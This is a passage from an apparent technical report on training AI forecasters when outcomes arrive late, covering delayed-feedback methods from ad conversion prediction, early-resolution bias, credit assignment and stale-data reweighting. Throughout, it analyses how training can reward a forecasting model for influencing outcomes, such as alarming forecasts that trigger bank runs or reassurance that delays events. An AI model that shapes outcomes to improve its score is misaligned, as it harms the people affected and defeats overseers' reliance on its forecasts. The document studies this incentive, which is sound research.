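*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends regret to outcomes that change partly because of the predictions and partly for outside reasons, such as the rise in interest rates that also hurt the bank. Its guarantee for repeated retraining is weaker when outside conditions fluctuate quickly.

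Arora and colleagues propose a different measure, policy regret, which compares the learner's score with the score it would have had by using another option from the start. No bandit algorithm can guarantee that policy regret will grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the effects of a choice can last forever. If the effects end after a fixed number of rounds, an algorithm can guarantee slower growth by using each option in long blocks.

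Policy regret includes the effects of influence but counts any influence that improves the score as a benefit. A newspaper that always published 90% would have a policy regret of 0.090 − 0.054 = 0.036 per forecast, because always publishing 100% scores better by causing more runs.

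## What goes wrong when a system trains before every question has resolved?

The bandit learners described above learn from a forecast only when its score arrives. A developer can also train on forecasts that are still open, but has to assume something about their missing outcomes. The simplest assumption is that an event that hasn't happened yet never will.

Online advertising companies have dealt with this problem for more than a decade. Many advertisers pay only if a person who clicks on an ad then takes a specific action, usually a purchase, so the company that places the ads has to estimate how likely each click is to lead to a purchase. It retrains its model often because products and campaigns keep changing, but some purchases come long after the click. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) reports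 that in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of purchases came within an hour of the click and 13% came more than two weeks after it.

If the company trains on yesterday's clicks and records every click without a purchase as a "no", some of those records will be false negatives because the customer buys later. The model then underestimates how often people buy, especially for products that people take a long time to choose. Waiting a month would correct most of these errors, but the model would have no data on campaigns launched in the meantime.

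### Chapelle's model of a missing purchase

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, treats a click without a purchase as one that either will never lead to a purchase or hasn't led to one yet. The model has two parts that train together. One estimates the probability *p* that a click will ever lead to a purchase, and the other estimates how long the purchase will take if it comes. Chapelle assumes that these delays follow an exponential distribution with rate *λ*, so if a click will lead to a purchase, the chance that the purchase is still to come after time *t* is e^(−*λt*). Both *p* and *λ* depend on the ad and the user.

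Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the model's likelihood, which is the probability it gives to everything observed so far. Each click contributes one factor:

- **The purchase came after a delay *d*.** The click had to be one that leads to a purchase, which has probability *p*, and the delay had to be *d*, which has density *λ*e^(−*λd*). The factor is *p* × *λ*e^(−*λd*).
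- **No purchase has come, and the click is *e* days old.** Either no purchase will ever come, which has probability 1 − *p*, or one will come later, which has probability *p* × e^(−*λe*). The factor is 1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*λe*).

Training adjusts *p* and *λ* to maximize the product of these factors. For a brand-new click without a purchase, the factor is 1 whatever *p* is, so the click has no effect on the model. As the click gets older, the factor approaches 1 − *p*, which is what an ordinary "no" would contribute. A missing purchase therefore comes to count as a "no" gradually, and sooner for items that people usually buy quickly.

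The second factor also gives the probability that a click with no purchase yet will still lead to one, which is *p*e^(−*λe*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*λe*)). Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, alternate between estimating this probability for each open click and refitting the model with those estimates. They also replace the exponential curve with one that can take many shapes, because real delays are often not exponential. In the Criteo data, for example, purchases cluster at 24-hour intervals after the click because people tend to browse at the same time each day.

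### Weights, temporary labels and waiting

Yasui and colleagues keep the incomplete records but change how much each one counts. If a third of purchases have arrived, each recorded "yes" counts three times, because it also stands for two purchases that haven't arrived yet. Each recorded "no" counts less than once, because it may be wrong. To estimate these importance weights, they pretend that data collection stopped at an earlier date and check which purchases arrived after it. They prove that, with the right weights and enough data, the training loss matches the loss from complete records.

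In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) worked on Twitter's video ads, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model could seriously harm its performance. They recorded every ad view as a "no" immediately and added a second copy marked "yes" if the user later clicked. If the true click rate is *p*, the data eventually contain *p* "yes" copies for every "no", so the apparent rate is *p*/(1 + *p*), from which the system can calculate *p*. In live tests, their methods earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests than training with no correction.

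A temporary "no" can still mislead the model until its correction arrives. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, note that the problem is worst at the start of a sale, when clicks surge and most purchases are yet to come. Their method waits before labeling a click, then corrects the label if a purchase arrives later. Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *Real Negatives Matter*, also add a second copy of each confirmed "no" so that the kinds of clicks that lead to purchases don't appear too often in the training data.

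Waiting before training may be enough by itself. In tests on three advertising datasets, *Follow the Prophet* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) found that a simple model with a well-chosen waiting period outperformed every correction tested except the paper's own. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) proves that when the total time for collecting data is fixed, a moderate wait can be better than using labels immediately.

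*MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) divides the wait after a click into periods. For each period, the model estimates the chance of a purchase given that none came earlier. A click without a purchase can then count as a "no" for the first period as soon as that period ends, even though its final outcome is unknown. The method performed about as well as importance weights.

### The strongest recent result

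Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, report the strongest result among these recent papers. Their method, built at the video company Kuaishou, starts from a simple equation:

share of clicks with a purchase so far = share that will ever have one × fraction of purchases that arrive this early

If 1% of clicks lead to a purchase within an hour, the eventual rate could be 2% with half of purchases arriving that early, or 10% with a tenth arriving that early. Data from the first hour can't distinguish between these, so TWICE learns the timing separately, from purchases that arrive up to 30 days after the click. It also accounts for how many earlier clicks could have produced each purchase. Otherwise, a recent rise in traffic would make delays look shorter than they are, because most of the purchases arriving now would come from recent clicks.

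Li, Sha and colleagues compared methods on the Criteo data, using two models as reference points. One treated each click's status after an hour as final, and the other was given the true 30-day outcomes. The table shows how much of the gap in log loss between these two models each method closed.

| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Chapelle's model | 24% |
| Importance weights (Yasui and colleagues) | 43% |
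| Waiting, then correcting (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| Best earlier method tested | 70% |
| TWICE (Li, Sha and colleagues) | 90% |

TWICE also ran for eight days on 10% of the traffic in a live advertising system. Once every 30-day window had closed, revenue was 1.9% higher and purchases were 2.1% higher than with the company's existing model, which already used a form of importance weighting. A delay model can therefore recover most of the information missing from incomplete outcomes, at least when delays are fairly stable, as TWICE assumes they are within each group of similar clicks.

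### A thousand questions at day 15

The same arithmetic applies to forecasting. Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 questions that each ask whether some event will happen by day 60, and 300 of them will eventually resolve to "yes". The developer trains the model on day 15, when 100 of those 300 events have happened. The other 900 questions are still open, and 200 of them will resolve to "yes". No question can resolve to "no" this early, because the remaining events still have 45 days to happen.

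| What the developer does with open questions | Calculation | Apparent rate of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as "no" | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Drops them | 100 / 100 | 100% |
| Uses a delay model | (100 / 1,000) ÷ (1/3) | 30% |

Counting open questions as "no" trains the model to give forecasts that are far too low, while dropping them trains it to predict that everything it is asked about will happen. A delay model recovers the correct rate by accounting for the fact that only one third of "yes" outcomes arrive by day 15. It assigns each open question a 200/900, or 22%, chance of ending in "yes".

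Importance weights give the same answer. Each "yes" counts three times and each open question counts as 7/9 of a "no", so the weighted totals are 300 "yes" and 700 "no". The temporary labels that Ktena and colleagues use would still give 10% on day 15, because 200 of the corrections have not arrived yet.

The delay model's estimate is less precise than one made from complete outcomes. Dividing by one third triples both the rate and its random error. If the questions are independent, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on day 60. The developer also has to get the one-third figure, most likely from older questions that ran for the full 60 days.

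### When influence changes only the timing

Suppose the developer then starts publishing the forecasts, which makes events happen sooner but causes no extra ones. A bank that would have failed on day 40 now fails on day 10. There are still 300 "yes" outcomes by day 60, but 150 of them have happened by day 15. The delay model is still based on one third having arrived by then, so its estimate is 15% ÷ (1/3) = 45%. This follows from the equation above, but nobody has measured such an effect in a forecasting system.

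The data on day 15 would look the same if publication had caused 150 extra events without changing the timing. The final total would then be 450, and 45% would be the correct forecast. Only the later outcomes can show whether the forecasts changed how many events happened or just when.

A supervised update would pull the model's forecasts towards 45%, worsening its expected Brier score on the final outcomes from 0.21 to about 0.23. The influence would make the model less accurate, but the update would not specifically favour forecasts that sped events up.

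A policy gradient could favour forecasts that hasten events, even when the final outcomes stay the same. Suppose the model forecasts 60% on each question and the developer scores it against the corrected rate. If the forecasts don't affect when events happen, that rate is 30% and the expected Brier score is 0.30. If they speed events up, the rate appears to be 45% and the score improves to 0.27. If the developer scored them on day 60, both sets of forecasts would get 0.30.

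Forecasts below 50% create the opposite incentive, which is to delay events. If the model forecasts 20% and its reassurance delays half of the early events, only 50 will have happened by day 15. The corrected rate falls from 30% to 15%, and the expected score improves from 0.22 to 0.13. If the delayed events still happen by day 60, the model will have been rewarded for reassurance that prevented nothing.

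The developer could fix the delay model by updating it with the new timing, in which half of the "yes" outcomes arrive by day 15. The estimate would then be 15% ÷ (1/2) = 30% again. But the developer can only learn the new timing from completed questions with published forecasts, and the first of those will not be available until day 60. If alarming forecasts speed events up more than mild ones do, the developer will also need a separate delay estimate for each kind of forecast.

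Advertisers have seen something similar during sales. In *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that purchase rates at the online retailer Taobao fall before a sale, jump during it and then recover. In one sale, the model predicted only a third of the actual purchases. They mainly blame the sudden change in the purchase rate, and add that delay corrections don't work at such times because they assume a stable pattern of delays. Some shoppers may be holding off until the sale starts, but discounts also create purchases, so the change in purchase rates isn't only a matter of timing.

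Their solution was to retrain the model on similar past sales whose outcomes were all known. A forecasting developer could do the same only with records from an earlier period when published forecasts had a similar effect.

### Questions that resolve early

A developer might unintentionally drop open questions by building a dataset from questions that have already resolved. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A "yes" could not have been known until 2026, so a forecaster who realised that the question came from a set resolved by 2025 could work out that the answer was "no" without knowing anything about the Queen's health.

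Paleka and colleagues looked for this problem in existing test sets. In one, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had resolved by the cut-off date. This bias can make a model look better than it is in testing, and in training it would teach the model to favor whichever answer can arrive first. For example, if questions ask whether banks will fail within twelve months, a training set made from those resolved by month six would contain only failures.

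To avoid this, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the cut-off. None of the 1,000 questions would qualify on day 15, and all would on day 60. This rule prevents a bias towards one answer, but the data will still favour questions that resolve quickly. Some test questions in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) had eight standard resolution dates, but only the first three, at 7, 30 and 90 days, had passed by the cut-off. A training run with the same cut-off would include no outcomes from the later dates.

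Early resolution can also bias a method designed to handle delay. In the approach Tejera Vicente and colleagues describe, a click counts as a "yes" as soon as a purchase arrives, but it counts as a "no" only if its period ends without one. Clicks partway through their period can therefore add a "yes" but not a "no", which should push the estimated purchase rate up. Holding back each "yes" until the end of the period would avoid this.

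A training cut-off also affects which kinds of influence can earn a reward. Suppose a model publishes forecasts that two banks will probably fail within twelve months. The first forecast starts a run, and that bank fails within a week. The second makes lenders gradually withdraw, and that bank fails in month ten. If the developer trains in month six on the questions that have resolved, only the first forecast earns a reward. If the developer counts open questions as "no", the second forecast gets a penalty for being too high.

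If the developer waits until each question's deadline has passed, the two forecasts enter training together after month twelve. Until then, the model trains on shorter questions, where influence has to act quickly to change the answer. Slower influence can still be rewarded later, but only if the developer keeps the forecast and later checks the outcome. FutureWorld does not do this for questions it has discarded.

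## How can a late outcome credit the wrong forecast or the wrong cause?

A developer who waits for every deadline and keeps complete records can match each outcome to the forecasts that predicted it, but can't tell from those records why the outcome happened. The bank may have failed because of the forecast, the rise in interest rates or both, and the model may have made several more forecasts about the bank before it failed.

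*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines temporal credit assignment as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influenced a later outcome. Sometimes an early action helps only if the right actions follow it, as when an agent has to pick up a key long before it reaches a door. At other times the later actions make no difference, and the result just takes a long time to appear. A single forecast is mostly like the second case, but a model that keeps forecasting the same bank may influence the bank again before the outcome is known.

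### Credit by position in time

Most reinforcement learning methods credit an action with its return, the sum of the rewards that arrive after it, whatever caused them. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues call this "post hoc ergo propter hoc" (Latin for "after this, therefore because of this") in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Many methods also discount rewards, shrinking them by a fixed percentage for each step since the action. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) describes discounting as a "temporal prior" because it treats recent actions as more relevant regardless of what they did.

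Suppose the model puts the bank's chance of failure at 30% on day 0, 50% in month six and 80% in month ten. The bank fails in month eleven, and all three scores arrive then. Each forecast's reward is the negative of its Brier score, and the three rewards add up to −0.78.

| Forecast | Its own reward | Full return | Return discounted by 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: 30% | −0.49 | −0.78 | −0.24 |
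| Month 6: 50% | −0.25 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Month 10: 80% | −0.04 | −0.78 | −0.70 |

If the training system treats the year as one episode, the full return penalizes all three forecasts equally. Discounting penalizes the most accurate forecast most, because it was made last. Most methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return at that point. A good baseline removes much of this error, but the system has to learn the baseline from the same late outcomes.

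FutureWorld avoids the problem by giving each forecast only its own score. But separate scores can still misplace the credit for influence. If the day-0 forecast started the withdrawals, it also made the month-ten forecast more accurate. Separate scoring credits that gain in accuracy to the month-ten forecast, which may have influenced no one. The full return would credit some of the gain to the day-0 forecast, so it could reward a model for raising an early alarm that makes its later forecasts easier.

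Over long delays, discounting also shrinks the reward for accuracy as much as the reward for influence. At 10% a month, only about 2% of either reward remains after 36 months. Schubert (2022) argues in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* that if every action in a sequence was necessary for the result, all should get equal credit, which discounting cannot provide.

Credit can also go to the wrong steps within a single forecast. A language model may run dozens of searches and write thousands of words before it gives a probability. Zhang (*From Reasoning to Agentic*, 2026) notes that training methods that compare groups of attempts usually give every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt the same credit. A wrong tool call in the third turn then gets the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it. If an alarming forecast scores well, the update also reinforces any pointless searches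 before it.

These errors shrink with enough data. A pointless search comes before good scores about as often as before bad ones, so its credit averages out. Mesnard and colleagues point out that crediting by order is correct on average but noisy, so the learner needs a lot of experience. How much it needs depends on how many other things affect the outcome before it arrives.

### How other events dilute a forecast's effect

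Suppose a bank's condition changes each month by a random shock with a standard deviation of σ, and the shocks accumulate. The bank counts as failed if its condition is below a certain level on the resolution date. If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance of failure is 50%. Publishing a forecast permanently lowers the bank's condition by 0.1σ.

After *n* months, the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of σ√*n*. If they follow a normal distribution, the push raises the chance of failure by about 0.04/√*n*, or 4.0 percentage points after one month and 0.67 points after 36 months.

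The number of forecasts needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size. The shift after 36 months is a sixth as large as the shift after one month, so detecting it takes about 36 times as many forecasts. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 2,500 published and 2,500 unpublished forecasts on one-month questions, or about 89,000 of each on 36-month questions.

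Training has to detect the same small shift. If the published forecast is 80%, the push improves its expected Brier score by 0.024 after one month and by 0.004 after 36 months, whereas the outcome of any one question changes the score by 0.6. Influence is still rewarded on average, but the reward is smaller after a longer delay because the forecast affects the outcome less, and it is harder to distinguish from noise.

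Dilution can weaken the reward for a small gain in accuracy more than it weakens the reward for influence. Suppose the model discovers a loss that leaves the bank 0.1σ closer to failure. The correct forecast then rises by 4.0 points for a one-month question and 0.67 points for a 36-month one. Making that correction improves the expected Brier score by the square of the shift, so the reward for it falls by a factor of 36 from the shorter question to the longer one. The reward for influence in the example above falls only by a factor of six.

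The forecast's push toward failure may also grow, as it can in a bank run. The table shows how many percentage points the forecast adds to the chance of failure if the push stays the same or grows by 10% a month after the first month.

| Months until resolution | Push stays the same | Push grows | Push and shocks both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 0.67 | 18 | 1.7 |

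If only the forecast's push grows, it eventually becomes larger than the shocks, and a longer delay gives the forecast more influence. If any bad news can start withdrawals, the ordinary shocks grow too, and the forecast's effect levels off at about 1.7 points. Real bank runs could resemble either case.

An effect can also avoid being diluted if it happens quickly. If the question is whether the bank will fail within 36 months, no later shock can change the answer once a run has destroyed the bank in the first week.

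### Shocks that hit every forecast at once

So far, each bank has had its own shocks, which average out over many banks, but a rise in interest rates hits all of them together. With 1,000 independent questions that each have a 50% chance of "yes", the share of "yes" outcomes typically differs from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the typical difference is about 16 points, and raising the number of questions to 10,000 barely reduces it.

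If the developer compared forecasts published in one year with unpublished forecasts from another, that variation would hide an effect of 0.67 points. Comparing forecasts from the same period removes most of the problem, because the same shock affects both groups.

Long delays make shared shocks a bigger problem. A system that asks one-day questions gets a new set of shocks every day. With one-year questions, ten years of training contain only about ten separate sets of shocks, however many banks the questions cover. In a bad year, alarming forecasts about banks score well together, and the update reinforces all of them, including those that had no basis and those that nobody read. The investment agents in *MemTrial* made a similar mistake when they attributed the whole market's performance to their written lessons.

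### One published forecast and three that nobody read

Comparing several forecasts on the same question removes the shared shock, but it can give credit to the wrong forecast. Suppose the model samples four forecasts for one question, as FutureWorld's models do, and they are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The developer publishes only the 0.8, and this causes the event, which would not otherwise have happened. Each forecast's credit is its reward minus the group's mean reward of −0.30.

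| Forecast | Reward | Credit | Credit if the developer had published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 | +0.26 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.06 | +0.14 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.8 (published) | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.34 |

The 0.6 forecast gets positive credit even though nobody read it. The 0.2 forecast gets the largest penalty, although it would have been the most accurate if the developer had published nothing. The update makes both high forecasts more likely, so one forecast's influence also reinforces similar forecasts.

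Later outcomes can correct this. If the model publishes 0.6 next time and nobody reacts, the event doesn't happen and the forecast scores badly. The correction arrives the next day if the delay is one day, but if the delay is a year, the model may make thousands more forecasts first.

Subtracting the group mean does not always prevent training from rewarding a forecast for influencing the outcome. The published forecast caused the event, which raised its reward by 0.60, from −0.64 to −0.04. Its credit also rose by 0.60, because the group mean would have been −0.30 whether or not the event happened. If the four forecasts had been 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.80, the credit would have risen by only 0.06. Subtracting the mean therefore cancels most of the benefit only when the forecasts are close together. Some versions of this training also divide by the spread of the group's rewards, which would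 make the small remaining benefit large again.

*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) describes a common variant that compares each attempt with the mean of the others. Here it would make all four credits a third larger without changing their signs or order.

### Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual methods assign credit by comparing what happened with what would have happened after a different action. In an example from Mesnard and colleagues, Alice is learning soccer and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because a teammate, Megan, is very good. An ordinary policy gradient would reinforce everything Alice did. A baseline that took Megan's skill into account would have predicted the win, so Alice would get almost no credit for it.

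The baseline can use information that becomes available only after the action, as long as the action did not affect it. Suppose that 10% of banks like the one in the example fail in a normal year and 60% fail when interest rates rise sharply, and that the model usually forecasts 30%. When the bank fails, the reward is −0.49. If the baseline is calculated for a normal year, it is −0.13, and the forecast gets a penalty of 0.36. If the calculation includes the rise in rates, the baseline is −0.33 and the penalty falls to 0.16.

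A developer could not add the deposit withdrawals to the baseline in the same way, because the forecast may have caused them. Adding them would hide some of the forecast's influence, but it would also distort the reward for accuracy, since the withdrawals are evidence of which forecast the model published. In the extreme case, the baseline accounts for the whole outcome, and the learner is trained as if its actions had no effect. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

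One test of the counterfactual method used a game where an agent can pick up a key in one room, collects apples in a second, and can open a door in a third if it has the key. The apples' value varied randomly between games and was usually much larger than the reward for opening the door. An ordinary method needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the counterfactual method quickly and consistently learned to open it. In a simpler task with adjustable noise, the counterfactual method did better when the noise was high but slightly worse when there was almost none, because it attributed some results of the agent's actions to chance.

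### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment compares how often a model chooses an action overall with how often it chose that action in cases that ended a certain way. Suppose the model gives an 80% forecast to one in five similar banks, but to two in five of those that failed. The method gives the 80% forecast half of the reward for a failure (1 − 0.2/0.4). If the two proportions were equal, the forecast would get no credit.

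Schubert found that a model using the true hindsight probabilities clearly outperformed ordinary time-based credit on every task tested. Estimating those probabilities was harder, because they changed whenever the model did, and using data from a different model could make the estimates worse. A version that used information about which parts of the environment affected one another left out the irrelevant parts and always did better than the original.

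A newer method, counterfactual contribution analysis, estimates how an action contributed to the event that earned the reward, without using every detail of the final situation. Selvakumar notes that this reduces false credit. For example, the full record of a failed bank might include news stories that quote the 80% forecast. Those stories would reveal the model's forecast even if the forecast had no effect on the bank.

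### Dividing credit among several causes

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, set four requirements for credit:

- An action that did not cause the outcome gets none.
- An action that did cause it gets some.
- A larger effect earns more credit.
- An action earns more credit when the alternative behaviour is more probable.

The method replays an episode with some actions replaced, reusing the original random events as long as the replay matches what happened. It tries different combinations of actions and averages how much each action changed the result. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a shared payoff.

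The averaging matters when causes overlap. Suppose the model publishes alarming forecasts about a bank in January and June, and either alone would have made the bank fail. The bank still fails if only one is removed, so testing them one at a time gives neither any credit. Removing both saves the bank, and the Shapley value gives each forecast half the credit. A third forecast that nobody read gets none. If the rise in interest rates would have destroyed the bank anyway, none of the forecasts gets any credit.

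Li, Lee and Bareinboim tested the method in a 100-step game where the first move leads to one of two branches. The last move decides the reward in one branch, and a coin flip decides it in the other. Their method correctly gave the last move no credit when the coin flip decided the reward. With noisy rewards, it learned to choose the better branch more reliably than all ten alternatives. Without noise, several alternatives did as well or better.

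In a second game, the agent could take a small reward at any step or keep going for a larger one at the end. Only the new method still learned to keep going when the game was longer than ten steps, and it needed a memory that replayed the most important moves. It learned from fewer episodes, but each one required 16 simulated replays, so it did not use less computation overall.

### Finding causes without a simulator

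A bank's year cannot be replayed like a game. Instead of relying on replay, Corcoll and colleagues use a language model to read a record of what happened and identify the earlier events that best explain the outcome. The system then moves the reward to those events. In Crafter, a survival game, this method earned about twice as much reward as another language-model method when episodes were 1,000 steps long. An ordinary method did little better than random play.

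A language model could do the same for a bank by reading a year of news. If it correctly concluded that the forecast had started the bank run, the system would move the reward for the failure directly to the forecast. But the model might choose a plausible explanation that was wrong, and Zhang warns that such judgements are only proxies for causal credit unless someone checks them against real interventions.

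Selvakumar's method uses a statistical test to find which parts of the environment an agent's actions change, and credits only the decisions that change those parts. In a task where one decision determined a reward 50 steps later, an agent using the method learned to decide correctly in an average of 1,532 episodes, compared with 3,327 for an earlier method that learns to predict the final reward. A bank would find the method difficult to use because a forecast there changes many things slightly, and some of those changes leave no record.

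For language-model agents, Selvakumar gives extra credit to tool calls that change something, such as sending a message. In a test of everyday computer tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 35% to 46%, but each method had only one training run.

### How to measure a forecast's effect

Zhang proves that a text record may not show even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose half of all banks have a hidden weakness, the model publishes a warning about exactly those banks, and every bank survives. Two explanations fit this record equally well. The warnings may have saved the weak banks by prompting rescues, in which case warning every bank instead of none would raise the survival rate from 50% to 100%. Or the weak banks may have been safe anyway, and a warning would have destroyed the strong ones, in which case warning every bank instead of none would lower the survival rate from 100%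 to 50%.

One solution is to return to the same starting point, try a different action and compare the results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if everything else stays the same. This works in software and games, but for a bank it would require a model of how depositors, lenders and regulators respond to forecasts. Any error in that model would cause an error in the credit assigned.

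The other solution is to vary which forecasts the developer publishes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why this is necessary when the forecast always follows from the same information. Suppose each unit of debt raises a bank's risk of failure by 3 percentage points directly, and each 10-point increase in the forecast raises the risk by another 2 points. If the forecast rises by 5 points per unit of debt, each unit raises the risk by 4 points in total. The data would look the same if debt raised the risk by 4 points directly and the forecast had no effect.

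Adding random variation to the forecasts separates the two explanations, because banks with the same debt then receive different forecasts. The developer has to record each published forecast and the information behind it. The results apply only to the range of forecasts tried. If the developer varies forecasts between 20% and 40%, estimating the effect of a 90% forecast requires further assumptions.

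Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found ways to measure the effect without randomizing. If the public sees only a "high risk" or "low risk" label, for instance, a developer can compare banks just above and just below the cutoff. This comparison measures the label's effect near the cutoff, but applying the result to other banks requires assuming that the label affects them all equally.

Language models that sample their forecasts produce some random variation. If the model samples 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the same bank and the developer publishes one at random, the developer can measure how the published number affects such banks. The same variation also makes it easier for policy-gradient training to reward the model for influencing outcomes.

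Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested a related method that switches predictions back and forth. In their simulations, longer trials made a prediction's influence easier to detect because it had more time to build up. But detection became much less reliable when sudden outside changes came more than once per trial. They had no real data with a known effect of this kind on which to test the method.

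Experiments like these raise practical and ethical problems. Gower-Winter and colleagues' method requires some predictions to be deliberately wrong, and a randomly chosen forecast of a bank failure could start a run. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that rules prevent lenders from assigning interest rates at random. Spillovers can also make a forecast's effect look smaller than it was, because a run that spreads from a bank with a published forecast to banks without one shrinks the difference between the two groups.

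### Better credit can reward influence more precisely

Counterfactual credit does not remove the reward for influence. Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that their method gives the same average update as the original reward and leads to the same best policy. Mesnard and colleagues' method also keeps the average update the same while reducing the noise. If causing bank runs improves a model's score, the model will still learn to cause them, and it may need fewer examples.

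The number of forecasts needed could fall sharply when delays are long. If interest rates and other outside information explained three-quarters of the variation in outcomes, detecting the 36-month effect would take about 22,000 forecasts of each kind instead of 89,000. For the same reason, the reward for influence would be easier to pick out during training, as would the reward for accuracy.

Withholding credit from non-causes would not fix the four-forecast example either. The unread 0.6 forecast did not cause the event, but it determined its own Brier score, so it can still receive credit for that score. Removing the effect of a forecast's influence on the event requires a different reward.

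The developer could score every forecast against what would have happened if it had published nothing. In the example, the event would not have happened, so the 0.8 forecast would get a reward of −0.64 instead of −0.04. The counterfactual oracle that Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed does this without estimating any effects, because it trains only on hidden forecasts. However, its published forecasts are wrong whenever publication changes the outcome.

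When people have read a forecast, the developer has to estimate what the outcome would have been if the forecast had not been published. If the estimate accounts for only three-quarters of the forecast's effect on the outcome, the forecaster can still earn a reward for the remaining quarter. When questions take 36 months to resolve, a developer may not have enough forecasts to tell whether there is any effect to remove.

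## What happens when the model is updated before the outcome arrives?

The developer may replace a model before its forecast resolves, as happened twice in the bank example. The stored forecast is then stale data for a policy gradient, because the third version might have run different searches, reasoned differently and published a different number.

### Reweighting an old forecast

The usual correction is to multiply an output's credit by the importance ratio, which is the new model's probability of producing that output divided by the old model's.

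Suppose the old model made alarming forecasts half the time, with an average reward of −0.10, and calm ones the other half, with an average reward of −0.30. The new model makes alarming forecasts 80% of the time and calm ones 20%. Dividing the new frequencies by the old ones gives weights of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for alarming forecasts and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for calm ones. The reweighted average reward is 0.5 × 1.6 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.30) = −0.14, which is what the new model would have scored on the same questions.

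Reweighting preserves rewards for influence as well as accuracy. If the alarming forecasts scored well because they caused bank runs, the new model gets credit for that too. The ratio corrects only for the change in the model, so the method assumes that depositors still react as they did a year ago. If the new model does something the old one never did, there is nothing to reweight.

The ratio for a language model's whole output is the product of the ratios for each token. If the new model is 2% more likely to produce each token, the ratio for a 500-token output is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. If it is 2% less likely, the ratio is about 1/24,000.

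The ratios average 1 over the old model's outputs, so at most one output in 20,000 can have a ratio as high as 20,000. A developer with a few thousand stored forecasts will probably have none that high, and if there is one, it can outweigh all the others. Changes in random directions partly cancel out, so random changes of about 2% per token would usually leave the ratio for 500 tokens between 0.6 and 1.4. If the random changes were about 10% per token, though, 10,000 stored forecasts would be only about as useful as 67 fresh ones.

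*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that reweighting stays correct on average at any delay. However, older data makes the ratios more spread out and the updates noisier. Limiting the ratios reduces the noise, but then the updates are no longer correct on average.

### Experiments with stale data

Many developers already train language models on slightly stale data to save time. In asynchronous training, some machines generate outputs while others update the model, so each output comes from a version of the model that is a few updates old by the time it is used for training. Most experiments with this method use maths problems whose answers a program can check immediately, so the lag comes from computation rather than from waiting for events.

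He and colleagues tested lags of up to 512 updates on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They compared three methods after 800 updates:

- **Ordinary GRPO.** This common policy gradient method compares several outputs for the same question. It uses a separate ratio for each token, which avoids the enormous products. It caps high ratios in outputs that scored above average but not in those that scored below, so a bad output that has become much more likely can dominate an update.
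- **Dropping outputs.** This method uses the ratio for the whole output and ignores any output whose ratio is above 1.28.
- **A group limit.** He and colleagues' own method keeps every output but limits the average ratio in each group of eight to 1.28. If seven outputs have a ratio of 0.5 and one has a ratio of 8.5, the average is 1.5, so the method shrinks all eight ratios by about 15%.

With no lag, the three methods ended up about equally accurate on 500 maths problems. With a lag of 128 updates, ordinary GRPO got 35% of answers right, compared with 55% for dropping outputs and 59% for the group limit. He et al. also prove that training with the group limit converges if the lag grows more slowly than the total number of updates. The guarantee fails if outcomes take about as long to arrive as the whole training run.

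In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied when ordinary GRPO breaks down completely. They gave the machines that generate outputs a new copy of the model only once every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Doubling this interval roughly halved the largest learning rate (the size of each update) at which training remained stable. This pattern is based on only three intervals and a handful of learning rates.

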